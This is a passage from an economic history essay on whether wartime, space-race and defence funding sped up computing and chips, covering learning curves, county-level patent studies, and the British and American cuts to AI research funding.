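Splicing is also a problem because the measure changes in about the same year as the trend, which could have created the break. Nordhaus found that addition time alone improved at almost the same pace as his full index between 1900 and 1978, so the break is real. He also ran billions of simple sums on a modern computer and found it about 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion on the index.

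Splicing does hide the fact that the line joins several technologies. Mechanical calculators had almost stopped improving. In 1946 a Japanese abacus champion beat the American army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan in four contests out of five. Relay machines appear in the record only between 1939 and 1944, after which vacuum tubes take over. The index also leaves out the day or more that ENIAC's operators spent plugging in each new problem, so it makes the first tube machines look better than they were. The break comes where the record moves from machines with moving parts to machines without them.

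A break in a single cost series can't show whether the war caused the change. If a peacetime team had built the first large electronic computer in 1949, the line would probably have bent in 1949 and looked much the same afterwards. The cost of calculation at any later date would have been about nine times as high as it was, because the steep part of the line would have started five years late. The archives are better evidence about who else was ready to build such a computer.

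Some researchers see no break at all. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* examines six series on storage, transmission and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. It rules out steady exponential growth in all six, but not growth that speeds up smoothly, with ever shorter doubling times. On that reading, growth was already speeding up before 1944. There are so few good observations from before 1940 that smooth acceleration is hard to distinguish from a sudden break.

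Nordhaus's record fits both laws poorly. Makers had produced about 8,200 calculators by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920, nearly seven doublings. At Wright's rate of a 20 percent fall per doubling, the cost should have dropped by more than three quarters. In Nordhaus's data, the typical cost of calculation fell by only a little over a third between the late nineteenth century and the period from 1900 to 1939. His costs include running the machine as well as buying it, which explains some of the gap, and the early data are crude. Even so, higher production without a better underlying technology did little to lower costs.

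Moore's law does no better, because the rate after 1945 was not steady. The cost of calculation fell 45 percent a year in the first decade, 22 percent a year between 1975 and 1985, and 74 percent a year in the decade after. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. The government's shrinking share of the market is an unlikely cause, since the military bought only about a tenth of American semiconductors by 1979 and the fastest progress came after that. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling fast when they counted new types of chip and cloud services, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

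### Wartime orders as an experiment

To separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time, economists need output that changes for reasons unrelated to cost and doesn't simply grow. American war production fits both conditions unusually well. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and generals ordered what the fighting required. In March 1942 the War Production Board issued contracting rules that put speed of delivery first and left out price. Orders also fell at times. Ford's output of the M-20 armoured car rose from nothing to 400 a month between May and September 1943, then dropped sharply by the following spring. The hours of work in each car kept falling anyway, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

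Lafond and colleagues collected three sets of records. The first covers labour hours per unit for 152 series of ships, aircraft and vehicles, including 23 copied from Ford's archives. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The third contains indexes of contract prices for branches of the War Department.

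They then compared changes in cost with changes in cumulative output. If cost falls faster in months when cumulative output grows faster, the difference measures learning. The time trend is how much cost would still fall if cumulative output stopped growing.

| Records | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Fall with time alone, per month | Share of total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
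| Hours of labour per unit | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

"Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?", a study of American military production in World War II, attributes the fall in costs roughly equally to experience and to time. This is good evidence that large orders can cut costs, since demand was mostly outside the manufacturers' control. It is weaker evidence for any particular learning rate. The estimated rates are all below Wright's 20 percent, and they differ between products by much more than the averages suggest. When each branch of the War Department is given its own time trend, the learning effect in contract prices disappears, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule it out. Different assumptions about how much manufacturers had produced before the war could raise the share due to time to about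 70 percent.

The effect of "time" here also includes government action, because it covers everything that cut costs whether or not a given product had been made in quantity. During the war, that included federal research, which grew very fast. Time alone cut labour per unit by about 2 percent a month, or more than 20 percent a year. Few industries reach that pace in peacetime, and the war probably accounts for some of it.

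Factories mostly made fixed designs in bulk, and military depots fitted the weapons afterwards. Chip makers replace their designs every few years, so they may carry less experience from one product to the next.

In *Learning by Necessity* (2023), the London School of Economics economist Ethan Ilzetzki followed 61 aircraft plants month by month, tracking the hours of work that went into the last plane each production line delivered. He worried that officials had sent orders to the plants that were already improving fastest, and older learning-curve methods showed signs of this in his data. This is also a reason to treat the aircraft figures of Lafond and colleagues with some caution.

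His solution was to use changes in demand that came from military strategy. If commanders wanted more bombers, every bomber plant got more work, however efficient it was. He therefore predicted each production line's demand from the output of all the other lines in the country making the same broad type of aircraft. On average, 1 percent more demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent. This figure measures the effect of current demand, not cumulative output, so it is not the b in Wright's formula.

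The extra demand had more effect on plants already running near capacity, whose productivity grew 60 to 100 percent more over the following year than that of plants with room to spare. The busy plants outsourced about 10 percent of their work hours to suppliers within six months, kept absenteeism down and tended to move from hand-building to production lines. Ilzetzki calls this learning by necessity. On this view, managers improve a process when they have no other way to meet an order, and would learn less from making the same number of planes without that pressure.

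Fairchild's repair of its low yields in 1963 looks similar. On a learning curve, the improvement would appear to be an effect of volume, but the pressure of the Apollo orders caused much of it.

For later chips, the best-known study is Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow's 1994 study of memory-chip makers. As Lafond and colleagues report, it found that firms learned a good deal from each other's production, including across national borders. An army that buys from one company may therefore be cutting costs for that company's rivals, at home and abroad. Irwin and Klenow found clear learning from one generation of chip to the next in only two cases out of seven. Buying a lot of today's chip might therefore do little to cut the cost of later generations, and a lead gained this way could disappear when the design changes.

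### Early chips without the government

These findings can be applied to chip sales in the 1960s. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) put the average price of a chip at $20 in 1963 and projected $1 by 1970. At a constant rate, that is a fall of 35 percent a year. Prices actually moved in jumps, and Electronics' *Has a Price War Broken out in Integrated Circuits?* (1964) reported that Fairchild had cut some types from $25 to $5. But extending the constant rate back to 1962 gives about $31, close to what MIT's laboratory paid Fairchild per chip for its second order that year.

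Dividing each year's sales by the average price gives the number of chips sold, and dividing non-federal sales by the same price gives the number private customers bought. By the end of 1968, buyers had bought about 236 million chips, including 135 million bought by private customers.

Between 1963 and 1968, cumulative output doubled eight times while the price fell by 88 percent. The full Wright effect assumes that experience caused all of that fall, so each doubling cut the price by 23.5 percent and b is 0.387. The half effect follows the wartime result and assumes that experience caused half of the fall in the log of the price and the rest happened with time, so b is 0.193. Applying the wartime split to chips is reasonable in one respect, because experience with chips grew at about 9 percent a month, within the range of 3.5 to 20 percent in the three sets of war records.

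Multiplying each year's price by the ratio of all chips to private chips, raised to the power b, gives the price without federal purchases. By the end of 1965 that ratio was 13.4 million to 3.1 million, or 4.3. Under the full effect, the price would have been 4.3^0.387 = 1.76 times as high, or $15 instead of $8.50. The actual price had been $15 about 16 months earlier, so the market would have been that far behind without federal buyers.

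| Year | Average price | Chips sold to date (millions) | Private purchases to date (millions) | Price without federal buying, full effect | Price without federal buying, half effect | Months behind, full effect | Months behind, half effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $31 | 0.13 | 0 | none | none | none | none |
| 1963 | $20 | 0.93 | 0.05 | $62 | $35 | 32 | 16 |
| 1964 | $13 | 4.1 | 0.5 | $29 | $19 | 23 | 11 |
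| 1965 | $8.50 | 13.4 | 3.1 | $15 | $11.30 | 16 | 8 |
| 1966 | $5.50 | 40 | 15.7 | $7.95 | $6.65 | 10 | 5 |
| 1967 | $3.60 | 103 | 52 | $4.70 | $4.15 | 7 | 4 |
| 1968 | $2.35 | 236 | 135 | $2.90 | $2.60 | 6 | 3 |

Wright's formula gives no price for 1962 because private customers had bought nothing, and the formula applies only to products that have already been made.

The delay shrinks quickly because the private market grew fast. Customers bought more chips in 1968 than in all earlier years combined, so losing the federal orders of 1963 would have made little difference by then. Early government buying has a lasting effect on price only if private demand would otherwise have grown slowly.

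The table assumes private customers would have bought the same number of chips at the higher prices, which overestimates their purchases. The next table changes that assumption and shows how far behind the market would have been in 1968. In each case, higher prices reduce private purchases, and the slower learning that results keeps prices high.

| Response of private customers to higher prices | Months behind in 1968, full effect | Months behind in 1968, half effect |
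|---|---|---|
| They buy the same number of chips | 6 | 3 |
| They spend the same number of dollars | 11 | 4 |
| They buy about 2% fewer chips for each 1% rise in price | 36 | 5 |

With half the Wright effect, the answer hardly changes, because prices keep falling with time whatever anyone buys. With the full effect and very price-sensitive customers, private customers would have bought only about 6 million chips in 1968 instead of 84 million, and a chip would still have cost about $8.60. The claim that Apollo and Minuteman created the chip industry requires a Wright effect and price sensitivity close to these.

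Other assumptions matter less, and several of them push the delay down:

- Federal agencies may have paid more per chip. Slomovic cites Commerce Department figures showing that in the mid to late 1950s the military paid about twice what private customers paid for semiconductor devices. If that held for chips, the government bought fewer of them for its money, and the six-month delay in 1968 falls to less than four.
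- Firms already had relevant experience. Fairchild had made planar transistors before it made chips. If those had taught the industry as much as five million chips would have, and b is estimated again to match, the delay in 1964 falls from 23 months to about 8, although the delay in 1968 rises from 6 to 9.
- Sales figures differ. Elektronik (1970) put American chip sales in 1968 at over $364 million, compared with $312 million in the series used here. Counting the difference as private purchases takes less than a month off the delay in 1968.
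- Price may not track cost. A firm that expects its costs to fall can sell at a loss to win customers, and a military supplier with no rival can charge far more than its costs.
- A chip of 1968 did more than a chip of 1963. The price of a given amount of circuitry therefore fell faster than the price of a chip, and a given gap in price amounts to a shorter delay.

The middle of these estimates is a delay of roughly one year in 1965 and half a year in 1968, shorter than the two or three years that seemed plausible from the sales record and adoption dates. Learning by producing can account for the longer delay only if the Wright effect was strong and private customers were sensitive to price. Otherwise the extra time has to come from something a price formula leaves out, such as the confidence other buyers gained from Apollo's test record, or the new factory capacity the Air Force paid for.

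### What a smooth trend can hide

People who doubt that governments affect the pace of computing often point out that it improved steadily through wars, recessions and changes of policy. They argue that if state funding had made a difference, the rate of improvement should have changed when funding rose or fell.

If the government buys a constant share of chips, its purchases leave no bump in the price trend. Suppose federal agencies had bought half of all chips every year. Without them, cumulative output would have been half as large at every date, and under the full Wright effect every price would have been 31 percent higher. On a logarithmic scale, the price line would have shifted up without changing slope. Chips would have reached each price about seven and a half months later, and nobody could have detected the government's effect from the actual price line.

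A bump can also be too small to see. After 1945 the cost of calculation fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so a one-year delay would change it by only that much. Estimates of the same early machine's performance can differ by a factor of three, equivalent to almost two and a half years of progress. A delay or gain of a year or two in the 1940s might therefore not be visible in Nordhaus's series.

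A trend can also stay smooth as private customers take over from public ones. Total chip sales rose every year from 1962 to 1968 while the federal share shrank. We can't tell from these totals whether private customers would have bought chips without the federal orders.

The slope may also depend on government spending. Every machine on Nordhaus's line after 1945 was built in a world where the American government paid for much of the early research and bought many of the products. Extending the line therefore assumes that kind of support continues, so it does not give a baseline without it.

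The smooth price trend counts against some large claims about government influence. If federal orders had been the main source of progress in chips, progress should have slowed permanently once the military became a minor customer, but it sped up after 1985. The wartime learning rates imply a shift of a few months or a year, which is too small to detect in a price series. Measuring it requires a case in which state spending changed for reasons unrelated to the technology's prospects, and a comparison with firms, fields or places where spending did not change.

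## Statistical studies of wartime and space-race research

Economists measuring the effects of government research funding have relied mostly on two cases. One is the American research effort of the Second World War, which started almost from nothing in 1940. The other is the space programme that followed the Soviet launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. In both cases the government was responding more to a foreign threat than to promising research results, though neither was a random experiment.

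### Comparing places

Most of the studies use a method called difference-in-differences. In a hypothetical example, two counties, Ashford and Brill, each file 100 electronics patents a year in the 1930s, and their totals rise and fall together. In 1942 the government gives a university in Ashford a large radar contract and gives Brill nothing. By 1970 Ashford files 300 patents a year and Brill files 200. Because Brill doubled its output without a contract, an economist would assume that Ashford would have done the same. The economist would therefore credit the contract with only the extra 100 patents a year, a gain of 50 percent rather than a tripling.

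The comparison assumes that without the contract, Ashford would have followed the same path as Brill. Nobody can check that directly, but economists can check whether the two counties followed similar paths before the money came. If Ashford was already pulling ahead in 1938, the government may have chosen a county that would have done better anyway. The same method works for industries, types of technology or groups of patents.

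### The wartime research office

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, who had conceived MIT's Rapid Arithmetical Machine, helped persuade President Roosevelt to create a committee to fund military research. A year later it became part of a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Until then the federal government had funded very little research outside agriculture. OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts with firms and universities, worth over $9 billion in today's money. At the peak of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share.

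Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected the records of every OSRD contract and matched the resulting inventions to all American patents. They sorted the patents into clusters, each covering one kind of technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home to MIT and Harvard. They calculated the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had paid for, then followed the clusters from 1930 to 1970.

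Before 1940, clusters that later received a lot of OSRD money grew no faster than those that received little. Patenting in the funded clusters rose sharply during the war, fell back afterwards, and began growing rapidly in the 1950s. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. The pattern was extreme in Middlesex County, where communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, returned to near their prewar level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level.

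Gross and Sampat found that patents citing OSRD inventions explain none of the growth, and that firms with OSRD contracts explain only a small part. The growth was also about as large in clusters where the government did little research after the war as in those where it did a lot. They conclude that the wartime work brought together enough people with experience in a new field to attract others. Local firms entered from other fields, distant firms moved their research in, new firms started, and the share of patents held by each cluster's largest owner fell. In these places, a temporary push seems to have had a lasting effect on growth.

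Gross and Sampat argue that OSRD chose its projects much more for their military use than for their long-run promise. It put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, for example, because rockets looked like a weapon for a later war. Its choice of contractors was less arbitrary, because it wanted whoever could deliver good results fastest. Nearly half of its money went to MIT, Harvard and the California Institute of Technology. The matching trends before 1940 are reassuring, but they can't rule out that the best electronics laboratories were about to pull ahead anyway.

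Gross and Sampat's basic calculation allows for only one general trend across all technologies. Electronics boomed everywhere after the war, and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had spent heavily on it, so some of that boom could be mistaken for an effect of OSRD. But when Gross and Sampat compared electrical and electronic clusters only with each other, they still found a 40 percent increase by 1970. Most of the overall result comes from that field.

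The gains from wartime R&D spending went entirely to counties that had been in the top 5 percent for patenting in the 1930s. According to the NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, the war effort set off growth in clusters that already existed. Similarly, war money produced results quickly for Tommy Flowers's team at the Post Office because the engineers already had the skills. The results would probably have been much weaker in a country without such institutions. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, also caution against generalising too far from the war.

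### Radar

Radar was one of OSRD's largest programmes. Bush's committee put its main radar laboratory, the Radiation Laboratory, at MIT, although Boston was not a centre of the electronics industry. A few scientists at MIT had worked with microwaves, the very short radio waves that the best radar used. The site was near an airport and the sea, which made testing easier, and MIT's president sat on the committee. Researchers came from all over the country. Most left after the war, but some stayed.

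In *Coordinated R&D Programs and the Creation of New Industries*, Gross and Roche (2024) examine what such programmes led to. In earlier work with Sampat on the same project, they matched the staff of the Radiation Laboratory and of Harvard's radar-jamming laboratory to their patents by hand. Gross and Sampat cite that work as evidence that wartime programmes laid the foundations of industries that appeared after 1945, which is consistent with how much early computers drew on radar.

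MIT made the boldest estimate of a timeline shift in its 1946 history of its radar laboratory, claiming that five years of work had "advanced knowledge in its field by 25 years". MIT had reason to be generous, and nobody has shown how it arrived at the number. The United States was also partly catching up. According to *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), an American defence study, it trailed Britain and Germany in radar between the wars, partly because nobody coordinated the research. Without the MIT laboratory, the Allies would still have had British radar. The 25-year estimate could be right, if at all, only in comparison with a world where no government funded radar, and governments in four countries were already funding it in the 1930s.

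Still, radar is among the better candidates for real acceleration. Gross and Sampat describe many wartime technologies as known ideas that no company had pursued. But the war work displaced other research. By the autumn of 1941, OSRD work already involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists and 52 percent of its leading chemists. A full account would subtract what they would otherwise have discovered, which a comparison of counties can't measure.

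### Local gains and national totals

Suppose Ashford files 300 patents in 1970 and Brill 200, as before. At least three histories could lie behind those numbers:

- Without the contract, both counties would have filed 200. The country gained 100 patents.
- Without the contract, both would have filed 250, but 50 patents' worth of Brill's inventors moved to Ashford to be near the new laboratory. The country gained nothing.
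- Without the contract, both would have filed 150, and Brill's inventors also learned from the radar work. The country gained 200.

The comparison measures only the gap between the counties, so it can give the same answer for different national gains. The gap overstates the national gain if the money draws people away from the county that didn't receive it, and understates the gain if knowledge spreads to that county.

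Gross and Sampat acknowledge that some invention may have moved to the heavily funded clusters, since clusters with only a little OSRD money declined after the war. They also found that in 1980, employment in electrical industries was about 90 percent higher in counties that had done related OSRD research, but they can't separate new jobs from what they call "share-stealing". Their results for places are therefore good evidence that the money changed where invention happened, but much weaker evidence that it increased the total amount of invention.

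To get closer to a national estimate, Gross and Sampat tested whether American patenting grew faster than British and French patenting in the fields that the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had funded. Before the war the trends were similar. By 1970, in the quarter of fields with the most OSRD support, American patenting had grown over 50 percent more than patenting in the other two countries. Because the study compares fields within each country, general war damage in Britain and France should not produce this result. But the American military kept funding electronics after 1945, and the study doesn't separate the effect of that money from the effect of OSRD's.

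This is strong evidence of redirection. In a second version of the test, which compared American and foreign inventors on American patents, American invention may even have slipped slightly in the fields OSRD funded least. A gain in electronics that is offset by a loss in chemistry does not increase total progress, but it could matter a great deal for the date of the computer, because moving inventors into electronics is one way to make electronic machines arrive earlier. A claim about whether funding changed a date therefore has to specify the technology.

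### NASA and the CIA's estimates

The space race is harder to study this way because NASA chose contractors that already had useful technology, and those firms might have grown without its contracts. The programme was large enough to have an effect. NASA received funding equal to over 0.7 percent of national output in the mid-1960s, and contractors employed about 90 percent of the people working on its projects in 1965.

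Kantor and Whalley avoided the problem by using evidence from the Soviet programme. They drew on declassified CIA reports about the space technology the Soviet Union was developing after Sputnik to list what a country needed to get into space, without looking at what NASA had chosen to buy. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies to find which industries in which counties already had the right skills. They compared manufacturing in those places with manufacturing elsewhere from 1947 to 1992. Trends in the two sets of places had been similar before the space race began.

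Industries with the right skills grew much faster once NASA's money arrived. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor put the growth in employment, output and capital at 35 to 50 percent. Other industries in the same county did not benefit, nor did neighbouring counties. The contractors grew without becoming much more productive, and the effects in the 1980s and early 1990s were not much larger than those in the 1960s and 1970s. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents of output, well below the 60 to 80 cents that Florida State University, where Kantor works, gives as typical for government spending. A 2023 draft gave a figure of $1.60, so older accounts of the study describe a much stronger effect. The published article calls the programme's local and national economic effects "only modest".

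Kantor and Whalley also considered whether migration made the local results misleading. They found that inventors moved towards places with space contracts. Using a model based on Donaldson and Hornbeck's railroad model, they estimated that this movement and the wider trade effects made little difference to the total.

These results count against the idea that the Moon programme made American industry broadly more inventive, but they are weaker evidence about chips. Fairchild's sales to Apollo would appear in the data as growth in a contractor's industry, but the lower prices that followed as unit costs fell reached customers everywhere. A computer maker two thousand miles away could buy the same cheap chip as one next door to Fairchild, so the benefit would not appear as a difference between counties. According to the draft, the estimates also probably miss spillovers from NASA's own centres,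 from universities and to industries other than manufacturing.

Kantor described the space race as an engineering feat that combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development" of them, without adding much new knowledge. This implies more acceleration than the article's modest numbers do. His description fits the history of the integrated circuit, which Kilby and Noyce invented before NASA had any use for it. But it is an interpretation, because the study measures output and employment, not when technologies arrived.

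Corrado, Cropper and Rao (2023) find a larger effect in *Space exploration and economic growth*. They estimate that space activity in the 1960s and 1970s raised American GDP by 2.2 percent on average after twenty years, a lead of about nine months in an economy growing by 3 percent a year. Unlike a comparison of places, an estimate for the whole economy includes benefits that spread to every county. But it has no untreated group for comparison, so other events of the period are more likely to distort it.

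Gaetani and Whalley (2026), in *Old Space, New Space*, find that the regions that led space patenting after Apollo still lead it today. They suggest that the government's most important contribution may have been creating a market where inventors could earn a return. This matches the record for chips, where the military's purchases did more than its research contracts.

### Whether public money replaces private money

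The studies of places don't show whether firms that get public money cut their own research budgets, an effect called displacement. Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti (2023), in *The intellectual spoils of war*, tested this with data on industries in many rich countries and on firms in France. A simple correlation between public and private research spending would mislead, because governments may give money to industries that are doing well or to ones that are struggling. The study therefore used defence spending. When a country's defence research budget rises, for instance because of a new threat, industries that usually do a lot of defence work get more money, whatever their own prospects.

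They found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 percent, privately funded research rose by 5 to 6 percent, so government money increased private spending rather than displacing it. The effect in dollars depends on the starting amounts. If firms spend $100 million and the government $50 million, an extra $5 million from the government would bring an extra $5 million to $6 million from the firms, or roughly a dollar for a dollar. Noyce's estimate for chips implies a far larger response, but it also included later government money, and companies were responding to expected sales as well as to research grants.

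When the government hires engineers, it can drive up their pay, so companies may spend more on the same number of people without doing more research. The blog Nintil cites a 1998 study by the economist Austan Goolsbee that found this effect. It probably explains only part of the increase in private spending that Van Reenen and colleagues found, because they also found that productivity rose.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, reach a less favourable view of defence research. They examined every large postwar change in the research budgets of five American agencies, tried to isolate those that were not a response to the state of the economy, and followed the whole economy for up to fifteen years after each one. Because they study the country as a whole, they don't have to work out whether one county gained at another's expense.

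Productivity rose slowly after an increase in non-defence research, with the clearest gains after eight to fifteen years. A 1 percent increase in the government's accumulated stock of research raised productivity by about 0.2 percent, or about ten weeks of growth if productivity grows by 1 percent a year. The researchers estimate that non-defence research accounts for at least a fifth of business productivity growth since the Second World War. They found little evidence of lasting gains from defence research. Private research spending rose strongly after an increase in defence research but fell back later, which suggests that some of the increase that Van Reenen and colleagues found may be temporary.

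Fieldhouse and Mertens found large gains from increases in non-defence funding, most of which went to NASA. That is hard to reconcile with the small gains that Kantor and Whalley found. Part of the explanation may be that the benefits spread over the whole country, which a comparison of counties misses. Another part may be that the large gains came from research at universities and government laboratories, which grew at the same time.

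The result for defence is also a limited guide to early computing. It averages over seventy years in which most of the money went to developing particular weapons, and secrecy kept much of the knowledge from spreading. Fieldhouse and Mertens say the benefits may take longer than fifteen years to appear. A few projects like the stored-program computer could be very valuable without changing such an average much.

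Both kinds of study find that benefits cross borders. Van Reenen and colleagues found that more public research in one country raises private research in the same industry elsewhere. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States captures only about half of the productivity gains from its non-defence research. Other countries are therefore an imperfect baseline. If OSRD's work also helped British and French electronics, the 50 percent gap in patenting understates OSRD's effect on electronics worldwide.

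### Did the war slow the economy?

Alexander Field, an economic historian, argues that wartime mobilisation slowed American productivity growth, because it pulled people and materials away from civilian work and because much of what factories learned about making weapons was of little use afterwards. The economist Robert Gordon argues that the war taught American industry to produce efficiently and was perhaps the most important cause of the rapid growth of the mid-twentieth century.

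Nintil compares their estimates of growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour and capital can't explain:

| Period | Field, per year | Gordon, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1929–1941 | 3.0% | 1.82% |
| 1941–1948 | 2.01% | 3.39% |

Field and Gordon find fairly similar total growth over the nineteen years, but they disagree about when it happened, and so about whether the war helped. Compared with an economy that had kept growing at its pre-1941 rate, the actual economy in 1948 was a little over two years behind by Field's numbers and about six years ahead by Gordon's. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of a timeline shift, because the earlier period begins at the peak of a boom and includes the Great Depression, which makes it an unusual baseline.

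Nintil sides with Field, giving him about an 80 percent chance of being broadly right, largely because his work came later and explains how his method differs from Gordon's. The blog also finds no acceleration around the war in long records for batteries, engines and lighting. Computing is the main exception, but Nintil warns that anyone who examines enough trends will find at least one that improved at the right time.

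The warning is fair, but historians have reasons to single out computing that don't depend on the trend, such as the Army's contract and the engineers' own accounts. Field's argument concerns the whole economy, and in 1948 computers were too rare to affect its productivity. He could be right that the war cost the country two years of general progress, even if it also brought the electronic computer forward. In that case, the war would have redirected effort on a very large scale, and computing would be one of the fields that gained.

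The factory studies fit this interpretation. Wartime plants quickly got better at making bombers and ships, but the lower cost per bomber did not make cars cheaper in 1946. In electronics, by contrast, skills transferred easily, for example from radar to computers.

### Opening Bell's patents

The 1956 settlement with AT&T covered the company's existing patents in every field, not only semiconductors, and required it to license later ones at reasonable rates. Martin Watzinger and three other economists studied the effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). They used citations in later patents to compare how often inventors built on Bell's patents and on similar patents owned by other companies.

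After the settlement, inventors outside telecommunications built on Bell's patents more than before, and the increase lasted for years. Free access to the patents made no difference in telecommunications, where AT&T still controlled the market for telephone equipment. Watzinger and his colleagues conclude that opening patents does little in a market that one company can still close to rivals.

The result supports Mowery's view that antitrust policy helped the chip industry, though it doesn't show by how much. Texas Instruments was already making transistors under licence before the settlement, which made it cheaper for such firms and for newcomers like Fairchild, founded in 1957, to use Bell's technology. Some of the extra inventions may again reflect redirection, coming from people who would otherwise have worked on something else. But free licences didn't take engineers away from other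 projects as a large contract does, so there is less displacement to subtract.

### Why patents don't date a technology

Most of these studies count patents, and a gain in patents has no fixed relation to when someone could first buy a computer or a chip. If electronics patenting grows by 4 percent a year, a 50 percent gain means only that a county reached a certain number of filings about ten years earlier.

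Patents are also a poor record of when inventions happened, as the early applications by Lilienfeld and Noyce showed. Eckert and Mauchly applied for the ENIAC patent in 1947, and the Patent Office granted it in 1964. Gross and Sampat had to use grant dates to compare American patents with British and French ones, which places ENIAC after the invention of the integrated circuit. The count omits Colossus, which the British kept secret. Gross (2019) found in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* that wartime secrecy orders on American patents also delayed later inventions.

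Some patents matter far more than others. In *The Public Origins of American Innovation*, Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that government-funded, privately owned patents make up only about 2 percent of the total but explain about a fifth of medium-term fluctuations in productivity. Gross and Sampat partly allow for differences in importance by giving more weight to frequently cited patents, and their results hold. Even so, a cluster with 50 percent more patents might contain many important inventions or none.

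To measure how far public money shifted dates, economists would need to compare places with and without it, using the dates of their first working machines or the speeds and prices of machines on sale. There were too few computers in the 1940s for this comparison, and by the time there were enough, designers everywhere had read the Army-funded EDVAC report, so places without public money had also benefited from publicly funded research.

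## State programmes and funding cuts in AI before 2012

Between the 1960s and the early 1990s, the American, British and Japanese governments put large sums into artificial intelligence, and the American and British governments also cut some of that funding. The cuts are useful evidence because historians can follow the people a grant supported after it ended and see whether they stopped, went abroad, joined a company or carried on under another name. If most of them carried on, the grant probably changed the timing of their results less than its size suggests.

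### ARPA's favoured laboratories

After Sputnik, the US Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). *A Protean Technology* (Everett, 2018) dates its support for AI to 1963, when J.C.R. Licklider, an official in its computing office, began funding a large project at MIT. ARPA funded a few well-connected groups without competitive review or demands for particular products. Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford.

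Without ARPA, American AI research would almost certainly have been much smaller. The National Research Council says the field grew largely on public money, and Haigh points out that in its first few decades AI produced little that a company could sell, which left it dependent on a few sponsors who could change their minds. American money for machine translation, for example, dried up after a government-sponsored panel wrote a damning report in 1966. Even so, Peter Toma, who had worked on translating Russian, took his system into a company, Systran, and sold it to the US Air Force and later to the European Commission. *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990) reported that Systran conveyed the meaning of official documents reasonably well, though people still had to edit the results.

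Funding tightened more broadly in 1973, when Congress barred DARPA from funding research with no direct military use because it worried that the military had gained too much power over universities. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, took on more of the responsibility for basic research, and DARPA's money came with more conditions.

From 1971 to 1976, DARPA spent about $15 million on speech recognition, seeking programs that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target but ran too slowly to be useful, and DARPA declined to fund a second round. IBM had been developing statistical methods for the same problem since the early 1970s, and James and Janet Baker, two Carnegie Mellon speech researchers, had joined it while DARPA's programme was still running. IBM continued after DARPA stopped,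 and in 1982 the Bakers founded Dragon Systems. When DARPA returned to speech research in the mid-1980s, it could adopt the statistical approach. The gap of about eight years therefore probably did less harm than it might have, because IBM was already funding the approach that won. It's hard to say how much the new rules contributed to DARPA's withdrawal, since Harpy also delivered less than the agency had hoped.

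### The Lighthill report

Britain's best-known cut followed a report by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside AI. Donald Michie, who had worked in Max Newman's group at Bletchley Park, started an AI group in an Edinburgh flat in 1963 and had a university department by 1966. By 1973 its robot, Freddy II, could assemble objects from a heap of parts, according to *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe 2007), a memoir by a later head of the department. The Science Research Council, which had helped fund the department, asked Lighthill to assess AI research. He spent 39 days on the report and charged £491.40.

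Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain. He saw little value in the work meant to connect the two, which was mainly on general-purpose robots, and he doubted that AI was a single field. He probably took this division of the field from Michie, who had proposed a very similar one in a report for the same council in the mid-1960s.

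Funding for British AI would probably have shrunk even if Lighthill had declined to review the field, although the usual story is that a hostile outsider ended it. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) draws on Lighthill's papers to identify two other influences on his review. Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, and he saw no such problem behind the work on robots. The council had also steered him before he began. Accounts of what it wanted differ. Howe says it was alarmed by quarrels among Edinburgh's senior staff. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) adds that Edinburgh and Sussex were both asking for expensive American computers, and Haigh thinks the council wanted a justification for withdrawing Michie's money. On any of these accounts, the council was already inclined to cut funding before Lighthill started.

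The report may still have made the cut deeper. Lam, a former civil servant who had sat on a research funding board, says that members of such boards, like jurors, often have no view of their own and are grateful when somebody offers a firm one. He thinks the report did far more damage than its text justified, especially among the great majority who had not read it.

What happened to the Edinburgh researchers is fairly clear:

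- Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a chemist who had turned to the study of the mind, sided with Lighthill. He coined the term "cognitive science" for his kind of work and moved to Sussex in 1974, where he developed methods for computer vision.
- The university gave Michie a small separate unit. He later complained of a "shotgun divorce" between the study of the mind and the engineering of knowledge, as Michie, in *Lighthill 17 years on*, put it in his reply to Lam.
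- The remaining department worked on automated reasoning and on teaching children with computers. One of its members, David Warren, developed a version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic.
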